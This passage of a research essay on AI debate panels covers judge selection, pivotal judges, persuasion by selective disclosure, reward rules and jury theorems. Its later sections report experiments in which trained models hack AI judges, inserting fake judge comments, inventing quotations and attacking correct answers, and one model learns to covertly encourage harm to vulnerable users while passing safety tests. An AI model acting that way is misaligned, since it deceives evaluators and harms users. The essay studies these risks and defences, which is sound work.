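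The effect of strikes depends on what the debaters know about the judges. Debaters who know nothing can only strike at random, which gains them nothing. Ford (2010), in *Modeling the Effects of Peremptory Challenges on Jury Selection and Jury Verdicts*, found that strikes have larger effects when the information about jurors is better, and that more strikes make juries more alike. The same information would also help a debater tailor its arguments once the panel is fixed. Hiding the judges' race and sex wouldn't prevent this, because in the mock-juror study, adding these details didn't improve the predictions at all, and nearly all of the most useful questions were about attitudes.

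A debater that has argued hundreds of training debates before the same judges may have learned how they vote, much as the random forest did, and might not need a questionnaire. The operator should therefore keep judges' voting records from the debaters and use a fresh panel. The answers to any questionnaire should go only to the person who rules on removals for cause.

For most panels, the best choice is to allow removal for cause but not strikes. Strikes mainly remove extreme judges, and under majority rule the operator can instead reduce the influence of a few extremists by adding judges. A larger panel also protects minorities. If a camp makes up a tenth of the pool, a random panel of six includes at least one of its members 47% of the time, and a panel of twelve does so 72% of the time.

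If the parties insist on striking judges, the operator can draw a separate list of judges from each camp and have both sides strike the same number from each list, so that every camp keeps its seats on the panel.

The operator can also measure the effect of the strikes by asking the struck judges to read the transcript and vote. This would be much easier than keeping struck jurors in court for a trial, but the judges shouldn't know that their votes don't count. Zeisel and Diamond also seated juries of people who hadn't gone through individual questioning and knew they weren't deciding the case. On the first ballot, 80% of them voted guilty, compared with 64% of the real and struck jurors combined.

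## Which judge decides a majority verdict, and how the reward rule changes that

When nine judges decide by majority vote, the obvious target for each debater is the centre judge. How much her vote matters to the debaters depends on how divided the other eight judges are and on how the debaters are rewarded, which the operator can change.

### The median voter theorem

The classic argument for aiming at the middle is the median voter theorem, which the economist Duncan Black published in 1948. Suppose the nine judges disagree only about the size of the road charge, and their ideal charges are $0, $2, $4 and so on up to $16. Each judge prefers the closer of two charges on the same side of her ideal. Economists call such preferences single-peaked, because a judge's support is highest at her ideal and falls on both sides. The median judge's ideal, $8, then beats every other charge, because it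 gets her vote plus those of the four judges who want to charge more if the alternative is lower, or the four who want to charge less if it is higher.

Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, gives the conditions: one dimension, single-peaked preferences, an odd number of voters and simple majority rule. A debate can easily violate them. The three-judge cycle described earlier depended on judge 3, who wanted no charge but preferred an all-day charge to a rush-hour one. With the options ordered as no charge, rush hour, all day, she likes the middle one least, so her preferences have two peaks.

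When judges differ on a second dimension, who the median judge is can depend on the issue. The judge in the middle on air pollution may be near the edge on fairness to people who live far out, so a debater who makes the debate mostly about pollution is partly choosing the median judge.

The theorem also concerns the answer that beats all others, whereas a debate usually offers only two. Suppose three judges have ideal charges of $4, $10 and $12 and must choose between $5 and $14. The median judge prefers $14 because it is closer to her ideal. But the judge at $12 would rather charge far too little than slightly too much, so she votes with the judge at $4, and $5 wins. The median judge loses even though all three judges have single-peaked preferences. Her vote is sure to match the verdict only if every judge prefers the option closer to their own ideal, whether it is above or below it.

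### What each judge's vote is worth

The theorem takes the judges' preferences as fixed, while a debater tries to change votes that are still uncertain. The more useful quantity is the pivot probability, the chance that a given judge's vote decides the verdict. On a panel of nine, that is the chance that the other eight split 4 to 4.

If a debater raises one judge's chance of voting for A without affecting the others, A's chance of winning rises by that increase times the judge's pivot probability. A judge's value as a target is therefore her pivot probability times how much an argument can change her chance of voting for A. The table applies this to the nine judges from the first section, whose chances of voting for A ranged from 0.90 to 0.10. It assumes an argument that multiplies one judge's odds of voting for A by 1.5, which raises an undecided judge's chance from 0.50 to 0.60.

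| Judge's chance of voting for A | Pivot probability | Rise in her chance | Rise in A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.33 | 3.1 points | 1.0 points |
| 0.75 | 0.35 | 6.8 points | 2.4 points |
| 0.50 | 0.39 | 10.0 points | 3.9 points |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 8.3 points | 2.9 points |
| 0.10 | 0.33 | 4.3 points | 1.4 points |

The centre judge is the best target, worth nearly three times as much as the judge at 0.10. Their chances of casting the deciding vote hardly differ, so most of her advantage comes from being undecided, which makes her easier to persuade.

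The pivot probabilities differ more when the camps are more predictable. If the four judges in camp X each vote for A with probability 0.95 and the four in camp Y with probability 0.05, the centre judge is pivotal 69% of the time and a camp Y judge 44% of the time. The same argument now raises the debater's chance of winning almost seven times as much when aimed at the centre judge as when aimed at a camp Y judge. A debater certain of the centre judge's vote would win 69% of the time on the original panel and 85% of the time on the polarised one.

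These figures assume that the same argument shifts every judge's odds equally, which is often wrong. Suppose the judge at 0.10 opposes the charge only because she thinks ambulances would have to pay it. If A corrects this in one sentence and moves her to 0.40, A's chance of winning rises by almost 10 points, far more than in any row of the table. A debater who knows the judges well should look for cases like this, and it would be good if it found them.

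Miller explains that a supermajority rule replaces the single pivotal voter at the median with two, one on either side. If A needed six of the nine votes, it would need the judge at 0.25 as well as the centre judge. But because the votes are uncertain, this changes the debater's incentives only slightly. The argument is worth 2.5 points with the judge at 0.25 and 2.4 with the centre judge.

Abstention can change the target too. Eldar and Hidir (2025) modelled politicians who target groups on social media when voting is a burden. In the model, a politician's best audience could be their own weak supporters and the opponent's strong supporters, but not the people in between. Eldar and Hidir offer this as an explanation for negative campaigning. An operator can remove much of a debater's incentive to discourage the other side's judges from voting by requiring every judge to vote.

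### Persuading a majority with true statements

Economists have also studied how much a persuader can gain by controlling what voters learn, even without lying. In the standard model, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011, the persuader designs an investigation and everyone sees its result. The voters know the design and draw the correct conclusion from the result, so the persuader can influence them only by choosing what the investigation can reveal.

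That can be enough to win every time. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Persuading Voters*, give an example with three voters that easily fits the road charge. Suppose the revenue will pay for a tram line to one of three districts, each equally likely, and one judge lives in each district. A judge gains 1.1 if the tram comes to her district and loses 1 if it goes elsewhere. Rejecting the charge gives everyone 0.

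With no further information, each judge expects to lose 0.3 if the charge passes, so all three vote no. If they learn where the tram will go, the two judges whose districts miss out vote no, and the charge still fails. But the debater can commission a study that names only one district the tram won't reach, chosen at random from the two losing districts. The judge in the named district votes no. The other two judges now each see an even chance that their own district will get the tram and expect to gain 0.05, so both vote yes. The charge always passes 2 to 1, although each judge would do better on average if it were rejected.

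This debater wins over a different majority depending on the result of the same public study, so it didn't need to pick one swing judge in advance. Alonso and Câmara also show that voters who would all agree if they knew the facts can be worse off in this way. Under simple majority rule, the persuader's influence always leaves a majority no better off than without an investigation. Under unanimity nobody is worse off, because the evidence has to convince everyone. But a rule that requires more agreement can reject good proposals, and on a contested question unanimity would rarely produce a verdict.

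The model has only one persuader. In a debate, an opponent who knew the tram's route could announce it, and the charge would fail. The example is most relevant where the opponent lacks that information, or where the format lets a debater present its evidence at the very end.

### Why private messages are more powerful

A persuader has more influence if it can tell different voters different things. *Persuading part of an audience* (Salcedo, 2019) describes a simple strategy that also works on nine judges. Suppose each judge thinks there is a 40% chance that the road charge will reduce traffic and will vote for it only if they come to think the chance is above 50%. The debater knows the truth. If the charge will reduce traffic, the debater privately tells all nine judges so. If it won't, the debater picks five judges at random and privately tells only those five that it will.

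A judge who gets the good news knows that it may be a lie. But she always gets it when it is true and only five times in nine when it is false, so she should now believe it with probability

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 5/9) ≈ 0.55.

Every judge who got the message votes for the charge, and the debater always has at least five votes. If it had to send the same message to the whole panel, it would claim that the charge works whether or not it does, so the judges would learn nothing from the claim and would vote no.

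*Persuading Voters in District-based Elections* (Castiglioni and Gatti, 2020) gives a case where a persuader always wins with private messages and never wins with a public one, even though it can't lie about how it chooses its messages. There are seven voters and three equally likely states of the world. Six of the voters form three pairs, and each pair supports the persuader's candidate only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its preferred state is the true one. The seventh voter always supports the candidate. To get four votes, the persuader needs voters from at least two pairs, but no public message can make voters two-thirds sure of two different states. In private, the persuader can recommend its candidate to the pair whose preferred state is true, to the seventh voter, and to one of the other four at random. A paired voter who gets this recommendation is exactly two-thirds sure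 that her preferred state is the true one, so she follows it.

The gap is much smaller if voters care about the verdict and consider when their own votes matter. In Salcedo's strategy, if the charge works, all nine judges vote for it and no single vote makes a difference. If it doesn't work, exactly five vote for it, and each of those votes is decisive. A judge's vote for the charge therefore matters only if the debater has lied to her, so she should vote no if she cares only about the verdict. *Persuading Strategic Voters* finds a similar problem more generally. The private messages that work best on voters who simply follow their beliefs also give each of those voters a reason not to vote as the sender wants.

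Chan, Li and Wang (2015), in *Discriminatory Persuasion*, allowed for this kind of reasoning. Their voters all want the same thing but need different amounts of evidence. With a public message, the persuader's best strategy is to target the median voter, which gives voters who are easier to convince more evidence than they need. With private messages, the persuader can use some of that extra evidence on voters who are harder to convince, to form several different majorities. Suppose the proposal is equally likely to be good or bad, and three voters need to be 60%, 80% and 90% sure that it is good. By their formulas, the persuader wins 62.5% of the time with a public message and 65.5% with private ones. They assume that winning over more voters takes stronger evidence in total. Without that assumption, the persuader can win almost every time with private messages.

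Whether private messages add three points or guarantee victory depends on how voters reason and which messages the persuader can send. Few real judges are likely to work out what their vote means if the others split 4 to 4, so an operator shouldn't assume the gain is only three points. In either case, the defence takes little effort. Private messages lose their advantage if voters can freely tell one another what they heard, as Chan, Li and Wang note, and a single public transcript has the same effect. The transcript has to include any answers that debaters give to individual judges' questions, and debaters shouldn't be able to write a separate summary for each judge. A phrase that only one judge understands could still work as a private message.

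*Persuading Voters* (Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti, 2019) also shows that a computer can quickly find the best private messages under majority rule, but that no efficient method can guarantee a public message within any given factor of the best one, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. This limit concerns the hardest cases as the problem grows, so it offers little protection to a panel of nine.

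Hiding details about the judges may not be enough protection either. *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections* (Heese and Lauermann, 2025) shows that in a large majority election, a persuader can get any outcome it wants without knowing in detail what the voters already know. But this happens in some equilibrium, one of possibly several ways all the voters could sensibly respond, and they may not settle on that one.

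Judges can also differ in how much they personally stand to lose by voting a certain way. A judge whose friends all support the road charge risks less by voting for it than one whose friends all oppose it. Chan, Gupta and colleagues (2019) found in *Pivotal persuasion* that a persuader can exploit such differences through private messages. When the persuader's preferred action is the wrong choice, the voters with the least to lose by voting for it are the most likely to do so. Keeping individual votes secret should reduce these personal risks.

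### Three ways to reward a debater

The operator can also change what the debaters aim for by using a different rule for the training reward than for the verdict. A panel can decide by majority while each debater is rewarded with its share of the votes, or with 1 or 0 according to the vote of a single judge drawn at random after the debate.

Under the majority reward, a judge's influence on a debater's expected reward is proportional to her pivot probability. Under the vote-share reward, each of the nine judges' votes contributes one ninth of the reward, however the others vote. When the reward depends on the vote of one randomly drawn judge, each judge's vote also contributes one ninth on average, because each has a one-in-nine chance of being drawn. The table shows how much a debater's expected reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, rises when the debater increases one judge's chance of voting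 for it by 10 percentage points.

| Reward | Centre judge | Judge at 0.10 | Standard deviation of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning the majority | 0.039 | 0.033 | 0.50 |
| Share of the votes | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.13 |
| One judge's vote | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.50 |

Weighting the judges equally changes little on this panel. An argument that multiplies a judge's odds by 1.5 still gains 2.3 times as much from the centre judge as from the judge at 0.10, compared with 2.8 times under the majority reward. The centre judge yields more because the same multiplier shifts a probability near 0.5 more than one near 0 or 1. On the polarised panel the ratio falls from about 7 to about 4, so the debater still has good reason to concentrate on the centre judge.

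Equal weighting matters much more when one side is already winning. Suppose five judges each have a 0.99 chance of voting for debater A, and the other four each have a 0.30 chance. Under the majority reward, raising one of those four judges' chances to 1 increases A's expected reward by only 0.012, so A has almost no reason to answer that judge's objections. Under the vote-share reward, the same change increases A's expected reward by 0.078.

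The drawback is that easily fooled judges are also worth pursuing in every debate. If one of those four judges would change her vote if flattered, a debater with a safe majority has little reason to flatter her under the majority reward. Under the other two rewards, it has as much reason to flatter her as in a close debate. Equal weighting stops a debater from ignoring most of the panel, but it still rewards votes won by manipulation.

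The vote share and the vote of one randomly drawn judge both weight the judges equally, but the vote share is the better training signal. A single vote is all or nothing, so the operator needs about 15 times as many debates to measure a debater's average reward equally precisely. Only the drawn judge has to read each transcript, however, so the single-vote reward takes about 1.6 times as much of the judges' time for the same precision. The operator must draw the judge after the debate, or at least keep her identity from the debaters, because otherwise they would have reason to persuade only her.

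### Deciding the verdict with one ballot

The operator could let the randomly drawn ballot decide the verdict as well. Theorists call this random ballot or random dictatorship, and its main advantage is that judges have no reason to vote dishonestly. A judge's ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then her first choice wins, so putting another answer first could only hurt her.

In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) asked which other rules have this property, considering every rule that takes voters' rankings and gives each answer a probability of winning. He showed that if no voter can ever gain by misreporting her ranking, the rule must be a lottery over two simple kinds of rule. In the first kind, only one voter's ballot affects the result. The second kind limits the result to two fixed answers. For example, drawing two answers at random and holding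 a majority vote between them is a lottery over rules of the second kind.

The rule in that example can pick an answer that every judge likes less than some alternative, if that alternative isn't one of the two drawn. If the operator rules out such results and there are at least three answers, the only remaining rules are lotteries over dictators, which draw one judge at random and adopt that judge's favorite answer. Random ballot is the lottery that gives every judge the same chance of being drawn.

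Gibbard called random ballot unattractive and thought any mixture of these rules "grossly defective" as a way for a community to decide. His theorem is about voters who misreport their preferences, so it gives no guarantee against debaters who target voters. With only two answers, voters already gain nothing by misreporting under majority rule, so random ballot adds no protection against misreporting.

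Random ballot makes the verdict much noisier. If the judges vote 6 to 3 for A, majority rule picks A, but random ballot picks B one time in three. Even at 8 to 1, it picks B one time in nine. A sponsor who lost could reasonably ask for another draw, which would bring back the problem of retries. For a question with two answers, the operator would do better to decide the verdict by majority and reward the debaters by vote share.

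### Do equal debaters cancel each other out?

Targeting may seem harmless if both debaters do it. Debate training can use two copies of the same model, which should be equally good at finding the centre judge and appealing to her. If one multiplies her odds of voting for A by 1.5 and the other divides them by 1.5, her probability of voting for A stays at 0.50, and so does A's chance of winning. Addressing her also has some merit, because when the judges differ along one dimension, majority rule should select the median judge's preferred answer.

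But the effects cancel only if both debaters know the same things about her. If debater A has learned how to raise her chance of voting for A from 0.50 to 0.80 and debater B hasn't learned how to respond, A wins about 62% of the time. Debaters that start as copies may come to differ if the operator trains them separately or if one side's sponsor supplies information about the judges.

They also need equally good material. Suppose the centre judge reacts strongly to any definite personal cost. The debater opposing the road charge can tell her that she will pay $10 a day, while the debater supporting it can offer only a forecast of cleaner air. Those appeals won't be equally effective on her even if the debaters are equally skilled. Speaking order can matter in the same way, as Liu and colleagues found with their detective stories.

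Even if the debaters' efforts to win over the centre judge cancel out perfectly, so that the verdict favours neither side, it still rests on a debate designed for one person. If both debaters spend the whole transcript on that judge's worries about early-morning cleaners, the other eight judges may never hear about the things that would have changed their minds.

An operator can check for unequal skill by having the two debaters swap answers in front of a new panel. If the same debater keeps winning whichever answer it defends, that debater is more skilled. If the same answer keeps winning whoever defends it, the test can't distinguish between that answer having the better case and it being easier to persuade the judge in the middle to accept it.

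## Evidence that advocates and AI models adapt to particular judges

In theory, a debater facing a panel that decides by majority vote gains most by trying to persuade the judge in the middle. It is less clear how often advocates do this, or whether it helps them win. Much of the evidence about people comes from the US Supreme Court, where nine justices decide by majority vote and the lawyers know who they are. The evidence about AI systems is newer and mostly concerns a single judge.

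### Lawyers and the swing justice

Anthony Kennedy, who retired in 2018, was for years the justice between four more liberal and four more conservative colleagues. Empirical SCOTUS (2017) examined the briefs in a case about a Colorado baker who had refused to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. There were three main briefs and 95 from outside groups, and the lawyers tended to cite Kennedy's own opinions, possibly more than the precedents alone required. This is a sensible way to court a judge, because it shows him that his earlier decisions already favour your side. But the baker won by 7 to 2 and would have won without Kennedy's vote.

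Citing a justice is also weak evidence that a brief targets that justice. SCOTUSblog counted which justices the briefs cite and found that the Solicitor General's office, which represents the federal government, cited Antonin Scalia most, with 80 pages of citations. Elena Kagan had 70 and Chief Justice John Roberts about 60. Scalia died in 2016, so the government can't have been seeking his vote, though it may have hoped to impress justices who admire him.

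Lawyers can also target the wrong justice. *What moves the Supreme Court's 'swing' justices?* (Segelken, 2013) reports that Peter Enns and Patrick Wohlfarth reviewed hundreds of decisions from 1953 to 2009. In a substantial number of cases, the median justice did not cast the pivotal vote, according to their abstract, reprinted in The Monkey Cage's *The Swing Justice* (2013). One likely reason is that different justices are in the middle on different issues, as with the road-charge judges.

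Lawyers before the current Supreme Court may have no single decisive justice to target. Above the Law points out that at least two of the six conservatives must join the three liberals to change a result, and that Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh both do so often but selectively. A lawyer who needs two of those six votes could target any of fifteen pairs.

It is hard to establish whether adapting to particular judges works. Schoenherr (2020), in *Attorneys, Merits Briefs, and U.S. Supreme Court Decision Making*, wrote that scholars understood very little about how the arguments in briefs affect decisions, because they had struggled to identify the arguments and measure their impact. Justices' votes from the 1970s and early 1980s suggest that good advocacy helped in less prominent cases but had no measurable effect in prominent ones, which the justices presumably cared about most. Judges with strong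 views on a contested question may be just as hard to persuade.

The best evidence that knowing a particular judge helps comes from former clerks, who spent a year or so as young lawyers working for one justice. Over forty years, a lawyer who had clerked for a justice was 16% more likely to win that justice's vote than an otherwise identical lawyer who had never been a clerk. The advantage was nearly as large, 14 to 16%, over lawyers who had clerked for a different justice, so former clerks' general skill doesn't fully explain it. Inside knowledge is the obvious explanation, though a justice may also trust someone she trained. An AI debater trained entirely in front of one judge is in much the same position as a former clerk.

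In school and university debating in the United States, learning judges' preferences is an accepted part of competing. Many judges publish a page about how they judge, including how fast debaters may speak and which kinds of argument they dislike, and teams read it before the round. Later rounds often have three judges, so a team can give up on persuading one of them and still win 2 to 1. Debaters evidently think that adapting to judges helps them win, but it is hard to measure how much, because a team that adapts well is probably good at the other parts of debating too.

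### Choosing the side the judge prefers

AI models also adapt when someone describes the judge to them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, asked four language models for their views on 300 moral and other subjective questions. They kept the 145 questions on which every model gave the same answer when the question was reworded. They then told a model that it had to convince a judge, described the judge as likely to disagree with the model's view, and asked which side it wanted to defend. In one example, a model that put duty ahead of retribution faced a vindictive judge who approved of vigilantes.

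All four models often switched to the side the judge seemed likely to favour, but rarely switched when they had no description of the judge. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.0001). The two OpenAI models switched more often when they expected an opponent, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often when they expected to argue alone.

The prompt made winning the goal, so picking the judge's side was a reasonable way to follow instructions. It doesn't show that training had given the models a habit of doing this. It also doesn't show that switching sides wins debates, because the AI judge never received the description and was told to stay objective. That judge sided with the same answer in about 85% of repeated debates on a question, which suggests that its own leaning, or the strength of the case, mattered more than who was arguing. The four models were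 also more persuasive when they defended their own views, so a debater that switches sides may do worse if it has misread the judge.

For a panel, the main danger is that nobody argues for the less popular answer. If the debaters choose their own answers and know that the centre judge favours the road charge, both have reason to argue for it. If both do, the panel never hears the case against it. Assigning opposite answers prevents this. Withholding descriptions of the judges until the debaters have chosen would also work, provided the debaters haven't already learned about the judges in training.

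### Finding the vulnerable two per cent

A model can also learn to recognise exploitable people without being told to look for them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to get approval from simulated users. In one setting, the users discussed personal problems, such as a temptation to take drugs. Most approved of sound advice, but some approved when the model encouraged the harmful behaviour. The model saw background information about each user, which included hints that those who approved of the encouragement were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

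Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to identify and encourage them while giving everyone else proper advice. This makes the behaviour hard to catch, because someone who checks conversations at random will mostly see good ones. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often rated the manipulative models no worse than before training. Mixing in safety training did little to reduce the harm but improved the models' test scores, which could give an operator false confidence.

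The hints were fairly plain, and another language model played the users, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model could spot gullible people from subtler clues. But being a small group didn't protect the gullible users, because each user talked to the model privately and the model could encourage one without losing the approval of any other.

With a single public transcript, by contrast, a debater that flatters a gullible judge may lose the votes of others who read it. If gullible judges are rare, most panels also won't include one. For example, if 2% of the pool are gullible, a random panel of nine includes at least one about 17% of the time.

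### Training debaters against one fixed judge

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained AI debaters to win debates, which none of the AI experiments described so far had done. The debates were over questions about short stories, and the judge could read only the passages that the debaters quoted. They found that training debaters to win made the judge more accurate, and described this as the first such result. However, the judge depended on the debaters for its information, and someone judging a question of value usually does not.

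Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a more capable system on competition mathematics, where nobody had privileged information. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the reward. One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays both debaters. Alice solves a problem, and Bob criticises her solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judges whether Alice's final answer is right and stays unchanged throughout training. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

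The judge votes on each debate eight times, and each debater's reward is the fraction of votes they win. If the judge sides with Alice six times, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. This resembles the vote-share reward, but all eight votes come from one model rather than a panel of different judges. No vote is more worth pursuing than another, so a debater can't learn to target a pivotal judge in this setup.

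Without Bob, Alice soon learned to exploit the judge. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She wrote with false authority and inserted comments that seemed to come from the judge or an opponent. These comments appeared in nearly all her solutions by 60% of the way through training. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed closely tied to the truth for much longer, and Alice's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. The table gives the highest accuracy each version reached on problems kept out of training, including a version in which the answer key supplied the reward.

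| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, without Bob | 72.6% |
| Judge, after reading Bob's criticism | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. That is only two percentage points, and the comparison is based on four debate runs and three without Bob. Kenton and colleagues thought it more important that accuracy didn't fall after the peak. Without an answer key, an operator can't tell when to stop training, so a method that keeps its gains is more useful than one that peaks early and then declines.

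These results depended on limiting how much Bob could write. In early runs without a limit, his criticisms grew longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards longer text. Accuracy also collapsed, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton's blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The researchers then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the reward of any debater who exceeded them. They think debate training will probably lead debaters to exploit the judge by default unless the rules restrict them.

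The limit also prevents Bob from explaining a subtle error properly. This would probably be a bigger problem on a contested question. A wrong sum takes one sentence to point out, but explaining why cleaner air doesn't justify a charge on people who live far out may take several paragraphs.

Even with the limit, Bob did not follow his instructions. One version told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end he rarely conceded anything and behaved as he did when told to attack. He found real gaps in Alice's reasoning, but he also quibbled over wording and used bold type and capital letters. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its reasoning step and limiting its response to under fifty words, Bob invented quotations and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply brought her accuracy almost back to its level with the normal judge, although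 she also used capital letters and accusations.

Two smaller results from Kenton and colleagues should concern an operator. When they trained on fewer problems, skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than mathematical skill did. They suspect that a judge makes the same kinds of error whatever the question, in which case a debater could learn its judge's weaknesses on one topic and use them on another. They also asked the judge to choose the better of two solutions, much as most debate panels choose between two answers. Alice learned to exploit that judge faster than a judge shown only one solution. That experiment had no critic, so an opponent might still have helped.

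### Critics who attack correct answers

Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent experiment with a similar design in which the judge did worse. The debater that proposed solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to make harsh, baseless criticisms, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers. When the critic spoke twice, it learned to agree at first and attack in its final turn, when the other debater could no longer reply. A stronger judge's performance declined in the same way, but more slowly.

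Kenton and colleagues point to a difference in the math problems. The model in the other experiment could already solve most of its problems before training, and the researchers had to limit its reasoning to make them harder. If most solutions are right, an honest critic has few errors to point out, which may be why the critic in that experiment made false complaints. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models, as well as the word limits. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most.

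Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that a dishonest critic, Bob, may not matter much, because developers discard him after training and keep only Alice's first answer. They compare him to a motivated defence lawyer, who may argue a weak case as long as the process leads to good results. In mathematics, developers can use an answer key to confirm that Alice's answers improved despite Bob's tricks. On a contested question, they would see only that her answers survived his attacks. She might have learned to avoid answers that Bob could frighten this particular judge into rejecting.

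Better AI judges are fooled less, but models can still learn to fool them. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school mathematics with various AI judges and no opponent. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were fooled less by the end (a rank correlation of −0.69 across 12 pairings of model and judge, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14). Within a family of models, larger judges also did better. Yet even the best judge went from accepting about a fifth of wrong answers to accepting around half. Another judge accepted 57% of one model's answers at first and 91% by the end, while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%.

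Using several AI judges may not solve this either. In another experiment on school mathematics, self-play raised the share of answers that a judge passed from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at 20%. A strict panel of three judge models still accepted 55% of the errors, so a new panel of different AI models would miss many of the wrong answers that had fooled the original judge. Requiring the judge to work out its own answer before using the candidate's reduced the share of wrong answers it accepted from 72% to about 1%. This defence works very well in arithmetic, but on a question like the road charge, a judge who answers before the debate is only stating her initial leaning.

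### From one judge to a pivotal judge

None of these experiments shows a trained debater identifying the pivotal member of a human panel and tailoring its arguments to that person. Kenton and colleagues' debaters exploited one fixed AI judge. Carro and colleagues' models adapted to a judge whose character they had read about. The model in Williams and colleagues' experiment came closest because it learned on its own which users to target, but it dealt with them one at a time, and each user's vote was independent of the others.

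A debater would need a lot of practice to learn this from wins and losses alone. On the nine-judge panel, the argument that multiplies one judge's odds by 1.5 is worth 2.5 points more with the centre judge than with the judge at 0.10. An 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level would require roughly 6,000 debates with each target. Few operators could pay nine people to read 12,000 transcripts, but that number is ordinary for AI judges. Each of Wang's small training runs produced about 10,000 to 16,000 graded answers.

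Seeing individual votes would make the task much easier. About 390 debates with the argument and 390 without it would be enough to detect that it raises the centre judge's probability of voting for the debater from 0.50 to 0.60. A debater might also skip this stage by training on AI judges that imitate the human panel, though what it learned would work on the human panel only to the extent that the imitation was accurate.

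An operator could check for this kind of targeting before involving human judges. It could train a debater with nine AI judges of different leanings, then test it against an opponent that was trained without them, replacing one judge at a time with a new judge of the same leaning. If the debater has learned to write for the centre judge in particular, its win rate should fall much further when that judge is replaced than when the judge with a leaning of 0.10 is.

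## Getting judges to vote on what they believe

Counting several votes makes sense only if judges vote for the answer they believe is right and don't all make the same mistakes. Pay, discussion, the voting rule and the debate itself can each undermine these conditions.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

The usual argument for a panel comes from Condorcet, the mathematician who described voting cycles. In 1785 he showed that, under three assumptions, a majority of judges is more likely to be right than any single judge, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the panel grows. The assumptions are that each judge is right more than half the time (competence), that one judge's error doesn't make another's more likely (independence), and that everyone votes for the answer she believes is right (sincere voting).

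If five judges are each right 60% of the time, the chance that at least three are right is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68.

If each judge has a 0.6 chance of being right, the majority is right 68% of the time with five judges, 73% with nine, and 98% with 101. If a debater lowers each judge's chance to 0.4, those figures fall to 32%, 27%, and about 2%. A larger panel magnifies the debate's effect on each judge, whether good or bad. Rhetoric that lowers each judge's accuracy from 60% by 8.6 points, the average shift in Liu and colleagues' detective stories, would reduce the accuracy of the 101-judge panel from 98% to about 61%.

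On a contested question, it isn't obvious what a judge could be right about. One could say that a judge votes correctly if she votes as she would after careful reflection, and that the right verdict is the one most judges would then support. The theorem's guarantee is much weaker under this definition, because the judges are no longer all looking for the same answer. Suppose five of nine judges would favour the road charge on reflection and four would oppose it, and each votes for her own considered choice 80% of the time. The panel then reaches the right verdict 61% of the time. If all nine would favour the same answer on reflection, the panel would reach it 98% of the time.

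### Why a sincere vote can be a mistake

In 1996 David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks questioned the assumption that judges vote sincerely. They showed that judges who share the same goal may still do better by voting against their own beliefs. A judge's vote matters only when it changes the verdict, and how the others must have voted for that to happen can itself be evidence about which verdict is right.

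Suppose debater A's main argument is equally likely to be sound or flawed. If it is flawed, each of five judges has a 30% chance of noticing a problem. If it is sound, each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking she has found one. A judge who notices nothing should think the argument is probably sound (56%), so her sincere vote is for A. Each judge is right 60% of the time, but the panel is right only 58% of the time, because at least three judges must notice a problem for a flawed argument to lose, and that rarely happens.

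When a judge has noticed no problem and expects the others to vote sincerely, her vote changes the verdict only if two of the other four have found one. In that case there is an 81% chance that the argument is flawed, so if she cares only about the verdict, she should vote against an argument she believes is sound. The voting rule causes this problem, since the panel would be right 71% of the time if one objection were enough to reject the argument.

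### Unanimous juries

*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) applied this reasoning to juries that must be unanimous to convict. Suppose nine jurors start out thinking guilt and innocence equally likely, and each then reads the evidence correctly 70% of the time. They consider convicting an innocent defendant as bad as acquitting a guilty one. A juror who reads the evidence as pointing to innocence can change the verdict only if the other eight vote guilty. If those eight are voting sincerely, the chance that the defendant is guilty is 99.7% even counting her own reading, so she should vote guilty too.

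But if every juror did this, eight guilty votes would not be evidence of guilt. In the model's equilibrium, jurors who think the defendant is guilty always vote guilty, and those who think he is innocent vote guilty 77% of the time.

| Rule and behaviour | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, sincere votes | 10% | 10% |
| Unanimity, sincere votes | 0.002% | 96% |
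| Unanimity, strategic votes | 20% | 48% |

Strategic voting makes a unanimous jury more accurate overall, but it removes the protection for innocent defendants, which is the main reason for requiring unanimity. Adding jurors makes wrongful convictions more likely. Under the same assumptions, a jury of three convicts 14% of innocent defendants, a jury of six convicts 19% and a jury of nine convicts 20%. The risk never approaches zero, however large the jury, a result that *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* calls the "Jury Paradox".

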